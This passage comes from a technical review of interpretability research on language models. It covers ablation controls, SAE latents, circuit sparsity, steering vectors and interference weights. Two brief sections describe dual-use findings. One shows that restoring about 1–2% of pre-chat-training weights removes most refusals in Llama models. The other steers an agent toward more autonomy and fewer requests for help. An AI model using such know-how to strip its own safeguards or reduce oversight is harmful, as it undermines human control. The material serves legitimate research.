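Other false findings would survive it, because their effects are much larger than chance would produce. For example, probes, which are simple models trained to predict a label from activations, also predicted sentiment better than guessing on the random BERT. Random layers still preserve some information about which words are in the text, so a probe can learn that "awful" is negative even if the network doesn't represent sentiment.

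The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with B randomised copies. If a copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

(1 + a) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is about 0.0099. The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe:

| Information the probe predicts | Model | Result compared with 100 randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | No layer significantly better |
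| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Final layers significantly better |

All layers of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing. The comparison shows that the probes could not distinguish what training added from what was already available in the words, not that BERT contains no information about sentiment. The choice of which parts to randomise also affects what the test measures. The geography test randomised only the later layers and kept the trained word embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, so it measured what the later layers add to that.

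A hundred randomised networks are enough to test one claim about a layer, but not thousands of claims about components. To reach the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.000005 for 10,000 components, this test would need about 200,000 randomised networks. Using fewer would require extra assumptions, such as that the random scores of different components follow the same distribution.

### Matched controls for attention heads

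Researchers can also compare a component with others in the same network. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) does this for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, after finding an error in existing ablation code.

GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's twelve heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which mixes them. The faulty code set a slice of the result to zero. For example, if two heads output *a* and *b*, and the matrix turns them into *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, setting the first number to zero removes part of both heads. Removing only the first head requires setting *a* to zero before the mixing, which leaves *b* and −*b*. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of top five heads did not overlap.

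In the main task, GPT-2 was given a list of four words, followed by the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. It got 99.5% of these right, but accuracy wouldn't show a drop in confidence if the right word still ranked first. On an arithmetic task it got 0%, so accuracy couldn't fall any further. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes gradually in both cases. With accuracy, many small effects would have been recorded as zero.

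Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to measure those effects. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. The average effect was 0.029 for the first group and 0.051 for the second, and no random set had as large an effect as the chosen set.

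These figures also give a rough idea of how concentrated the effects are. An average of 0.029 over 144 heads gives a total of about 4.2. The top five heads contribute about half of that, or 2.1, and the other 139 average roughly 0.015 each. The true split could be different, because some of those 139 effects are negative and effects measured one at a time may not add up. Still, the five strongest heads have clearly larger effects than the controls, though they don't account for the whole behaviour.

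The evidence that the five heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Ablating them harmed copying by 0.139 more than arithmetic, but 7.8% of comparisons with random heads would give a gap at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the gap shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the heads passed this test. Every ablation in the study set values to zero, and Huang notes that some of the effects could come from giving the network values that never occurred in training.

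SAE latents need controls matched on other properties, such as how often they are active. Ablating a latent that is active on half of all tokens will usually do more damage than ablating one that is active on a few, whatever either represents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore compares each latent with one that is active about as often.

### Latents that match a feature but have no effect when ablated

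A latent can point in the right direction and still have no effect when ablated. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this in a toy model like the one Elhage and colleagues used. The model stored 22 of its 32 features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained two TopK SAEs, one with 4 active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the most similar direction and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. A recovered latent was "causally inert" if it was never active on 500 inputs that contained only its feature, which means that ablating it on those inputs changes nothing.

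| SAE | Recovered, of 22 features | Recovered but inert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 active latents | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| 13 active latents | 18 | 3 (17%) |

Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, "up to 77%", for features that pass the similarity test. The table is more reliable, because the abstract's figure comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE in which 17 of 22 best matches were inert, and most of those matches had a similarity below 0.90.

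The two inert latents in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999, and the cause was superposition. The toy model stored some features as opposite directions on one axis, and the SAE learned a single latent for each axis. That latent was active on every test input for one feature and on none for the other. Bal's similarity measure ignores signs, so the latent counted as recovering both features. Matching with signs would have avoided this mistake.

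These cases also show that a null result can depend on the intervention. Ablating a latent on inputs where it is inactive has no effect, but Bal could still steer the model's output for the opposite feature by subtracting the latent's direction. Monitoring the latent would therefore miss the opposite feature, even though a researcher could use the latent to change it.

There is less evidence from real models. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inert. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examined latents related to translation in Gemma 2 and 3 and found that only one of the 22 that passed a strict discovery test had robust causal effects.

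### Discovery scores and the effects of interventions

Latents often fail causal tests because researchers find them through correlation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that correlations can't in general determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Researchers can't discover this from observational data, however much they collect, because the two activations never differ in it.

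Guo and colleagues measured the gap with SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. They selected latents by scoring how well each one helps to predict the model's output, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each task. This gave 756 pairs of a latent and a task. For each pair, they fitted a line to predict the output from the latent's activation and compared its slope with the true rate of change, which they calculated from gradients. In the typical pair, the true rate was only 3% to 5% of the slope.

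The correction had limited the share of latents with no real association, but it couldn't show that an association was an effect. The problem was that the researchers had tested for association instead of effect, rather than the usual problem of noise.

Gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, while the fitted lines were right in 17% to 35%. The lines scored below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The lines used only activations at the last token, so they predicted no change for latents that are active only earlier in the prompt.

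The choice of score also affected which latents looked important. Guo and colleagues used gradients to select a set of up to ten latents per task. For every model and task, ablating this set changed the output on new prompts more than ablating sets chosen by correlation did. Gradients are still a local approximation. They matched the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, but for steps five times a latent's largest observed activation, they were off by more than half the true effect in most cases.

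### Null results when effects may be many and weak

Suppose 5,000 components each lower an outcome by 0.001, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.01. A test of any one component has about a 5% chance of finding a significant effect, the same as for a component with no effect. Almost all the results will not be significant, but none of them is evidence against a combined effect of 5.

A confidence interval makes a single null result more informative. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the region of practical equivalence is −0.05 to 0.05, the component's effect is negligible for this ablation on these prompts. But 5,000 effects inside that region could still total as much as 250. To guarantee a total below 0.5, each effect would have to be below 0.0001. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, measuring it that precisely takes about 15 million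 prompts per component.

Pooling the evidence takes much less work. Besides computing the sum of squares described earlier, a researcher can count the p-values below 0.05. In the dense world, about 79 would fall below that threshold, compared with 50 expected by chance. This excess is about four standard errors if the measurements are independent.

A null result can also come from redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if A and B can each produce a behaviour alone, explanations with only A, only B or both reproduce the output equally well. Preferring the shortest explanation rules out the one with both, but doesn't decide between A and B.

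The most direct check is to ablate all the components with null results at once. A large change in the output means they matter together, through many weak effects or through redundancy. If the output barely changes, the remaining components are enough to produce the behaviour on those prompts.

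## How many components a behaviour needs

Researchers can test many components at once by ranking them, keeping the top k, ablating the rest and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The smaller the k that preserves the behaviour, the sparser its causes.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m be the average outcome over a set of prompts, such as the logit difference between two verb forms. Two scores describe a circuit C:

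faithfulness = [m(only C intact) − m(nothing intact)] / [m(everything intact) − m(nothing intact)]

completeness = [m(all but C intact) − m(nothing intact)] / [m(everything intact) − m(nothing intact)]

"Nothing intact" means that the researcher has ablated every candidate component. Suppose the outcome is 4.5 for the full model and 0.5 for the fully ablated model. If the circuit alone gives an outcome of 3.7, its faithfulness is (3.7 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. If ablating only the circuit gives an outcome of 0.9, its completeness is (0.9 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5), or 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.

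When effects simply add up, the two scores sum to 1. If the effects are also all positive, a plot of faithfulness against k is the cumulative effect curve. This no longer holds when components interact. The table shows the scores of a circuit that contains A but not B.

| How A and B produce the output | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both must be present | 0 | 0 |
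| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 |

A sum well above 1 suggests redundancy, and a sum well below 1 suggests that components depend on each other. With 500 redundant pairs, a circuit with one member of each pair is perfectly faithful, but only a circuit with all 1,000 components has a completeness of 0. The number of components a behaviour needs therefore depends on which score the researcher uses.

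The number of components needed also depends on the faithfulness cut-off. Suppose five components each contribute 0.8 to an output of 5, and 5,000 others each contribute 0.0002. The five larger components are enough for a faithfulness of 0.8, but reaching 0.9 takes 2,505 components. Plotting faithfulness against circuit size shows this long tail, which a single reported size would hide.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest circuits that preserved 80% of performance on four simple tasks, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits were made of connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Larger models had larger circuits. Circuit size could also change considerably during training while the model kept using the same algorithm, so it is a poor measure of how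 complicated an algorithm is.

A poor ranking can also inflate the count. If an important component is ranked 5,000th, the circuit must also include the 4,999 components ranked above it. The measured size is an upper limit on the smallest number of components that would pass the same test, so a small circuit is better evidence of sparsity than a large one is of density.

### Neurons and SAE latents

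Marks and colleagues compared circuits of SAE latents with circuits of neurons in Pythia-70M, counting a latent or neuron separately at each token position. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 latents preserved most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons preserved only half. Removing the behaviour took ablating only a few latents but hundreds of neurons. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as its activation vector had coordinates, so identifying a latent takes six more bits than identifying a coordinate, but this is far too little to offset how many fewer latents are needed.

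This comparison favoured the latents in two ways. First, an SAE circuit could include the reconstruction error of an entire vector as a single component. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to neurons, and they also tested circuits without these errors. Leaving out the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while leaving out the MLP and attention output errors did less harm. Second, their "neurons" were the coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, none of which comes directly after a nonlinear function.

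Arora and colleagues use MLP activations as neurons instead of MLP outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the down-projection matrix converts activations to outputs. It gives each neuron a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the MLP's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A single neuron's effect is spread over 4,096 output coordinates, so preserving the whole effect would require keeping nearly all of those coordinates. This could explain much of the hundredfold difference in size between circuits made of activations and circuits made of outputs.

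For each of four sentence structures, the researchers computed attribution scores on 300 pairs of prompts, selected the components with the highest scores, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. With RelP, which freezes certain nonlinear steps in the backward pass, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between MLP activations and SAEs trained on MLP outputs closed. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons per token, so 200 neurons is less than 0.05% of those at even one token.

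| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Neurons | Coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | MLP activations |
| Ranking | Integrated gradients | RelP |
| Neuron circuit | About 1,500 for half the performance | About 200 for nearly all of it |

The two studies used very different models, so the table alone doesn't show what caused the change. The experiments within Llama kept the tasks the same and separately varied where neurons were read and how they were ranked. They show that neurons had looked dense partly because researchers read them after the down-projection, and partly because integrated gradients ranked them less accurately.

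The difference between activations and outputs was also about a hundredfold in Gemma 2 2B, and still substantial in Gemma 2 9B. Increasing the number of SAE latents in the smaller model from about 16,000 to 65,000 made little difference to circuit size. The SAE circuits could still include whole error vectors, so the comparison did not favour the neurons.

The figure of 200 excludes attention heads, which a full list of causes would include. These tests ablated only MLP neurons and kept the attention layers running, so faithfulness here measures how much of the MLPs' contribution the circuit preserves.

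The scores within a circuit have no obvious cutoff between components that cause the behaviour and components that don't. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues listed the neurons in a 500-neuron circuit. At the last token, the highest score is 0.516, the tenth is about 0.2 and the twentieth is about 0.1. The top neuron activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so a short list of neurons can still be hard to interpret.

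Connections were much less sparse than neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, ranked the connections between them, and removed the weakest. They needed about 100,000 connections, or roughly 100 per neuron, to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour.

### Tracing the capital of Texas

Arora and colleagues also examined how the chat version of the same model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They wrote 50 such questions and used the sum of the five highest logits as the outcome. For each question, they kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that total, apart from 12 they excluded by hand.

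The Dallas question had 257 such neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had found matching groups in a different model using cross-layer transcoders.

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. They also scaled a single neuron from the "say a capital" group by factors from 0 to 2 across all 50 questions. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

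The experiment shows that some individual neurons have large and understandable effects, but the counts of 23 and 257 are not estimates of how many causes the answer has. The researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions, and the 257 depends on the threshold, which could exclude many small effects that add up to a large one.

The scores of the 257 neurons add up to at least 128% of the outcome. The total can exceed 100% because a signal counts again in each layer it passes through, and because negative scores offset positive ones. A neuron's score divided by the outcome is therefore not its share of a fixed total.

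### How the test affects the count

The set-up of these experiments can raise or lower the apparent number of causes. In the agreement task, components that detect that a verb should come next, or that favour "to be" over other verbs, raise the logits of "is" and "are" equally, so their effects cancel when one logit is subtracted from the other. The 200 neurons therefore help to choose between "is" and "are", but other neurons may be necessary for the model to produce either word.

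Combining several sentence templates can make a behaviour look denser. Marks and colleagues found that Pythia uses many of the same latents for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). The circuits for simpler sentences overlapped less with the circuits for these two structures, so a single circuit for every structure would have to be larger than any of the separate circuits.

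Mean ablation tests only whether a component needs to vary across prompts, so it can produce a smaller circuit than zero ablation. If a behaviour needs ten components and eight of them have the same value on every prompt, a circuit of the other two is perfectly faithful under mean ablation, while zero ablation would require all ten.

Mean ablation can also enlarge a circuit. If a neuron is 0 for singular subjects and 2 for plural ones, its mean is 1, a value that never occurs. With the neuron set to 1, a later component that switches on above 0.5 would switch on for every subject, as if all were plural. The circuit would therefore have to include the neuron even on singular prompts, where zero ablation would leave it unchanged.

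MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with zero ablation, and when they computed the scores without contrasting prompts. These results suggest that the ranking of the bases is fairly robust, but not that a circuit of 200 would be enough under other conditions. Both checks used the same templates and logit difference, so they don't show how many neurons agreement needs in ordinary text.

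Averaging over prompts can hide effects that change sign, and it can also make behaviour look better preserved than it is. Suppose the full model has an outcome of 4 on each of two prompts, the fully ablated model has an outcome of 0 on both, and the circuit gives 6 on one and 2 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4, so its faithfulness is 1, even though it is off by 2 on each prompt, half the full model's outcome. Plotting the error on each prompt would show this.

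### Learning the ranking

Ranking components by their individual scores ignores how they interact when many are missing. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the ranking directly on the task of keeping the right components. Their method gives each component a score, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random number k between 1 and one less than the number of components.
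2. Give each component a mask value of σ(score + c), where σ is the sigmoid function and c is the constant that makes the values add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's value partly replaced by its value on a contrasting prompt. A mask of 0.7 keeps 70% of the normal value and takes 30% from the other prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to better preserve the original answer.

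For example, with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Raising k raises every mask without changing their order, so one ranking gives circuits of every size, each contained in the next. The method needs no sparsity penalty, which would favour circuits of a particular size.

It assumes that the best small circuit is part of the best larger one, which isn't always true. For example, component A might be the best single choice, while B and C together do better than any pair containing A. In practice, the assumption seems to do little harm, because two older methods that learned a separate mask for each size still found nearly nested sets.

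Matryoshka attribution leads a public benchmark of circuit-finding methods with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The main score is the area under the faithfulness curve, where the horizontal axis is the share of components in the circuit. A method that reproduced the model's behaviour exactly at every circuit size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means many of the circuits exaggerate the behaviour. Small circuits hardly affect the score, because circuits with up to 1% of the components cover less than 1% of the axis.

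Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out both problems and propose a measure called compactness. It records how often the circuit still prefers the correct answer, and gives equal weight to each tenfold change in circuit size. On this measure, their method was better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others. One likely reason for the weaker results is that k is chosen uniformly, so with a million components, only about one training step in a thousand uses a circuit of fewer than 1,000. When they sampled small values of k more often, the method moved ahead on compactness but its area score fell. The best ranking for small circuits may therefore differ from the best one for large circuits.

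The same method can rank changes in a model's weights. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues asked how much of the resulting change in weights is responsible for refusals. They ranked rows of the weight matrices in two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and restored varying shares of them to their values before this training. Restoring 2% of the parameters in the smaller model and 1% in the larger one was enough to remove most refusals, while scores on tests of other abilities stayed close to the original. As the share increased, scores on a mathematics test changed little over a wide range and then fell sharply.

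One percent of 8 billion weights is still about 80 million, so the result is sparse only as a proportion of the model. The test is also closer to one of completeness than of faithfulness, because reversing these changes removes the behaviour but doesn't show that they would be enough to make the earlier model refuse.

### Concentration in steering vectors

Another way to count is to measure how many latents make up a direction that changes a model's behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) did this for five traits of a Qwen 3.5 model acting as an agent. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one meant to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it, and trained a ridge regression on the activations of 16,384 SAE latents to tell the two kinds apart. Multiplying each latent's direction by its regression weight and summing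 the results gives a vector that can be added to the model's activations.

The table shows how many latents carry a given share of each vector's squared norm. For example, if two perpendicular latents have weights of 3 and 1, the first carries 9/10 of the squared norm.

| Trait | Latents for 50% | Latents for 95% | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 48 | 315 | More actions, fewer requests for help |
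| Deference | 70 | 453 | Similar, within a narrow range of strengths |
| Persistence | 77 | 439 | No clear change of behaviour |
| Risk calibration | 83 | 529 | Fewer requests for help, but no more actions |
| Tool use | 113 | 595 | More actions, mostly web searches |

Calling these directions extremely sparse, as Yap does, may overstate how sparse they are, because squaring makes any list look more concentrated and the total of 16,384 includes latents that could not have contributed. Ridge regression gives a weight of exactly zero to any latent that is never active in its training data. The data came from the last token of each prompt, and the SAEs allow only 64 or 96 active latents per token, so many latents may never have been active.

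If weights are normally distributed, the largest 12% carry half of the squared norm and the largest 55% carry 95% of it. The numbers in the table are roughly what we would expect if between 400 and 1,100 latents had normally distributed weights and the rest had zero weight. The autonomy vector could therefore be dense over a few hundred relevant latents, with no small group that stands out.

Concentration also doesn't predict whether a vector works. Yap suggests that concentration may explain the success of the autonomy vector, which raised the average number of actions per scenario, not counting requests for help, from 0.30 to 2.10. But the tool-use vector changed behaviour despite being the least concentrated, while the more concentrated risk vector did not redirect behaviour. The regressions for tool use and risk used the same SAE and fitted their data about equally well. Yap steered with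 whole vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the top 48 latents would have been enough for autonomy.

### Sparse and dense probes

Probes measure how many components a researcher needs to read a property from a model, which can differ from how many the model uses. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most k MLP neurons, and lowered k from 256 to 1. They tested more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech, in seven Pythia models.

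On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but the trend differed between properties. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser with size, while those of parts of speech and compound words changed little. Neurons may also split in larger models, as latents do in larger SAEs. A neuron for capital letters might be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, which would make the general property look less sparse.

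A property that needs several neurons may be in superposition or may have several parts, and the number of neurons alone cannot distinguish these cases. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. A probe for living female football players might also need three neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "football", even if each neuron had a single meaning.

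A single neuron can also be an excellent predictor without mattering much to the model. Ablating a neuron specific to French text raised the prediction error on French by an average of 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The larger model may have relied on many other neurons or had a backup, and the probe could not have detected either.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse probes on SAE latents with dense probes on ordinary activations. On Gemma 2 9B, the researchers used 113 datasets, covering tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or the emotion in a tweet. For each task, they trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with other probes, including an L2-penalised logistic regression, which can use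 every coordinate of the activation vector.

With up to 1,024 training examples, probes did better when they used more latents and when the SAE had more active latents per token. The total number of latents in the SAE mattered little. Kantamneni and colleagues then simulated a researcher who picks the best method for each dataset using validation data. When they added SAE probes to the available methods, the simulated researcher chose them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new data fell slightly.

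If a few latents capture each property, the bet on sparsity implies that sparse probes should do best when data are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found no average benefit from adding SAE probes at any size. The SAE probes also had no advantage when class sizes were unequal or labels were randomly changed.

These results could mean that most of the properties are spread over many latents. But the SAE probes also lacked any information in the reconstruction error, and choosing latents one at a time can miss those that are useful only in combination. Probes performed better with larger k even though the SAE and the selection method stayed the same, which is cleaner evidence that the information is spread out, although it concerns what the latents predict rather than what they cause.

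On eight datasets whose test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language, sparse probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Some of the latents the probes relied on had apparently matched the training data only by coincidence. In two cases, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked latent improved the probe's AUC by 0.024 in one case and 0.052 in the other.

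## How many connections matter in a one-layer transformer

A list of the components behind a behaviour leaves out how they affect one another. Connections can be dense even where components are sparse, as in the Llama circuit whose 1,000 neurons needed about 100,000 connections. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in a language model small enough to estimate the effect of every connection between its units. A small share of the connections accounts for most of the useful effect, but that share still contains millions of connections.

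### Virtual weights and interference

Most components of a transformer are connected only through the residual stream, where one adds a vector and a later one reads from the result. The dot product of the vector the first writes and the weights the second reads with is called a virtual weight, and it gives the direct linear effect of the first on the second. For example, if one unit writes (1, 2) and another reads with weights (3, −1), the virtual weight is 3 − 2 = 1. A virtual weight is the same for every input, unlike an attribution score.

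Training can't set virtual weights independently, because they all pass through the same residual stream. Suppose each of five inputs should activate its own output without affecting the other four. In a stream with only two dimensions, the five directions might be evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, the virtual weights are the cosines of the angles between them. These are 1 for the five matching pairs, 0.31 for ten other pairs and −0.81 for the remaining ten. Only the five weights of 1 are useful for the task. The other 20 are interference weights, which are produced by superposition and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and half of them are almost as large in magnitude as the useful ones.

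This problem would remain even if researchers knew all five input and output features exactly, because the weights between them would still include the 20 unwanted ones.

### Weighting connections by coactivation

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports apparent interference in the virtual weights of larger models. It uses cross-layer transcoders, in which one latent can write to the outputs of several MLPs. The virtual weight between two latents is the sum of the vectors that the earlier one writes before the later one's layer, multiplied by the vector with which the later one reads. In an 18-layer research model, one latent promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to latents with no clear relation to games.

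Many large weights may never have any effect. The researchers took 1,000 latents that are active on addition problems and checked whether the two latents joined by each connection were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones joined latents that were never active together. The researchers treat this as suggestive, because a larger sample might include text that activates both latents.

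They therefore multiplied each virtual weight V by a measure of how active its two ends are together. If aᵢ is the activation of the source and aⱼ that of the target, the two versions are

expected residual attribution (ERA) = V × average of aᵢ, counting it as zero whenever aⱼ is zero

target-weighted ERA (TWERA) = V × average of (aᵢ × aⱼ) / average of aⱼ

A weight of 3 between two latents has a TWERA of 0 if they are never active together, while a weight of 0.1 has a TWERA of 2 if the source's activation is always 20 when the target is active.

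Sorting by TWERA brought many more understandable connections to the top of the list for the game latent. But it also promoted some extremely small weights, as in the second example, and it handles inhibition badly. If a strong negative weight always keeps its target inactive, the two latents are never active together, so the weight scores zero even though it may be important. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the dataset used to measure coactivation, so they are no longer based on the weights alone.

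Restricting the analysis to one subject also reduced interference. Among the latents active on addition problems, most connections made sense. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed latents for sums ending in 5.

### A toy model with known connections

In a trained language model, nobody knows which connections are the useful ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, therefore trained a small network to imitate a computation that they had chosen themselves:

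y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here x and y each have 128 entries, v is a constant, and A contains the intended connections. These fall into eight separate blocks, each with 16 inputs and 16 outputs. About 10% of the entries in each block are nonzero, so only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are intended. The imitating network has to compress x into 16 numbers, h = W_down x, before it computes ReLU(W_up h + b). Its virtual weights are the entries of W_up W_down.

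Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. One is the difference between the virtual weights and the ideal weights the network would have without the bottleneck. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. The two definitions can give different results, because a useful weight may still differ from its ideal value.

In this model, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. The researchers also trained a simpler version, in which each output copied one input, twice with different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other, which suggested a different way to tell the two kinds apart. Earlier work had found a similar pattern in one-layer language models.

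Olah and colleagues also tested whether ERA, TWERA, weight size and coactivation frequency could replace measuring the loss, which takes more compute. These substitutes looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many useful weights they found. They describe all of these results as very preliminary.

### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

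In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a real but very small transformer. It has one layer, with four attention heads, an MLP of 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

To describe the model with more meaningful units than neurons, they trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents on the MLP. The other units are the model's 4,096 tokens, its 1,024 positions and its 4,096 logits. At each place in a text, the input consists of one token and one position, which makes 5,120 possible input units. Six families of virtual weights connect these units:

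| Connection | Calculation | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Input to latent | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Latent to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Input to logit, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Input to latent, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Input to input, setting how much one attends to the other | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
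| Total | | 331,350,016 |

The expansion adds no capacity to the model. For example, the 16.8 million weights from tokens to logits come from multiplying two matrices with about 2.1 million entries in total. The expanded version computes the same outputs as the original if it adds back the transcoder's error. The virtual weights are fixed because the model has no normalisation, which would rescale them on every input.

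In one of the researchers' examples, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to the prediction: directly from the input, through attention and through the MLP. Each gives its highest score to a different wrong token (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but all three also score "E" fairly highly, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores. For example, if each path gave 5 to its top token, 3 to "E" and 0 to the other paths' top tokens, "E" would total 9 and each wrong token 5.

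The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Nothing in the data would lead a model to learn this connection if it could set each virtual weight separately. The connection probably arises because "IN" and "utions" share the residual stream with thousands of other tokens.

### Effectiveness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. One score, effectiveness, measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predictions with and without the weight.

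Let a be a list of how much the weight adds to each logit, and let p be the predicted probabilities of the tokens. Then

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a),

where Var_p(a) is the variance of the entries of a, weighted by p. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

This simplifies if the weight targets a single logit, j. A weight of size w then adds s × w to that logit, where s is the activation of the source, and nothing to the others. The mean of a is swpⱼ and the mean of its square is (sw)²pⱼ, so the variance is (sw)²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The formula becomes

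effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active or its target is an implausible next token. For example, if s is always 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.1, which is 500 times as large.

The average in this formula doesn't involve w, so one pass through the data is enough to score all the weights that target logits. For weights that target latents, Turner and colleagues recalculated the latent's activation without the weight, which also detects weights that keep a latent inactive. They estimated the effectiveness of every weight from about 537 million tokens. The scores were quite similar to the earlier measures based on coactivation.

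### Helpfulness

A weight's helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the researchers remove it, so it is positive if removal makes the predictions worse. The loss on one token is −ln p_t, where p_t is the model's probability for t, the token that comes next. This equals ln Z − z_t, where z_t is the logit of t and Z is the sum of e^z over all the logits.

Removing a weight that adds sw to logit j multiplies e^zⱼ by e^−sw. This changes Z by the factor

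r = 1 − pⱼ(1 − e^−sw).

If the next token is not j, the loss changes by ln r. If it is j, the loss also rises by sw, because the correct token has lost that much support. The average over the data is

helpfulness = average of [ln r + (sw if the next token is j, otherwise 0)].

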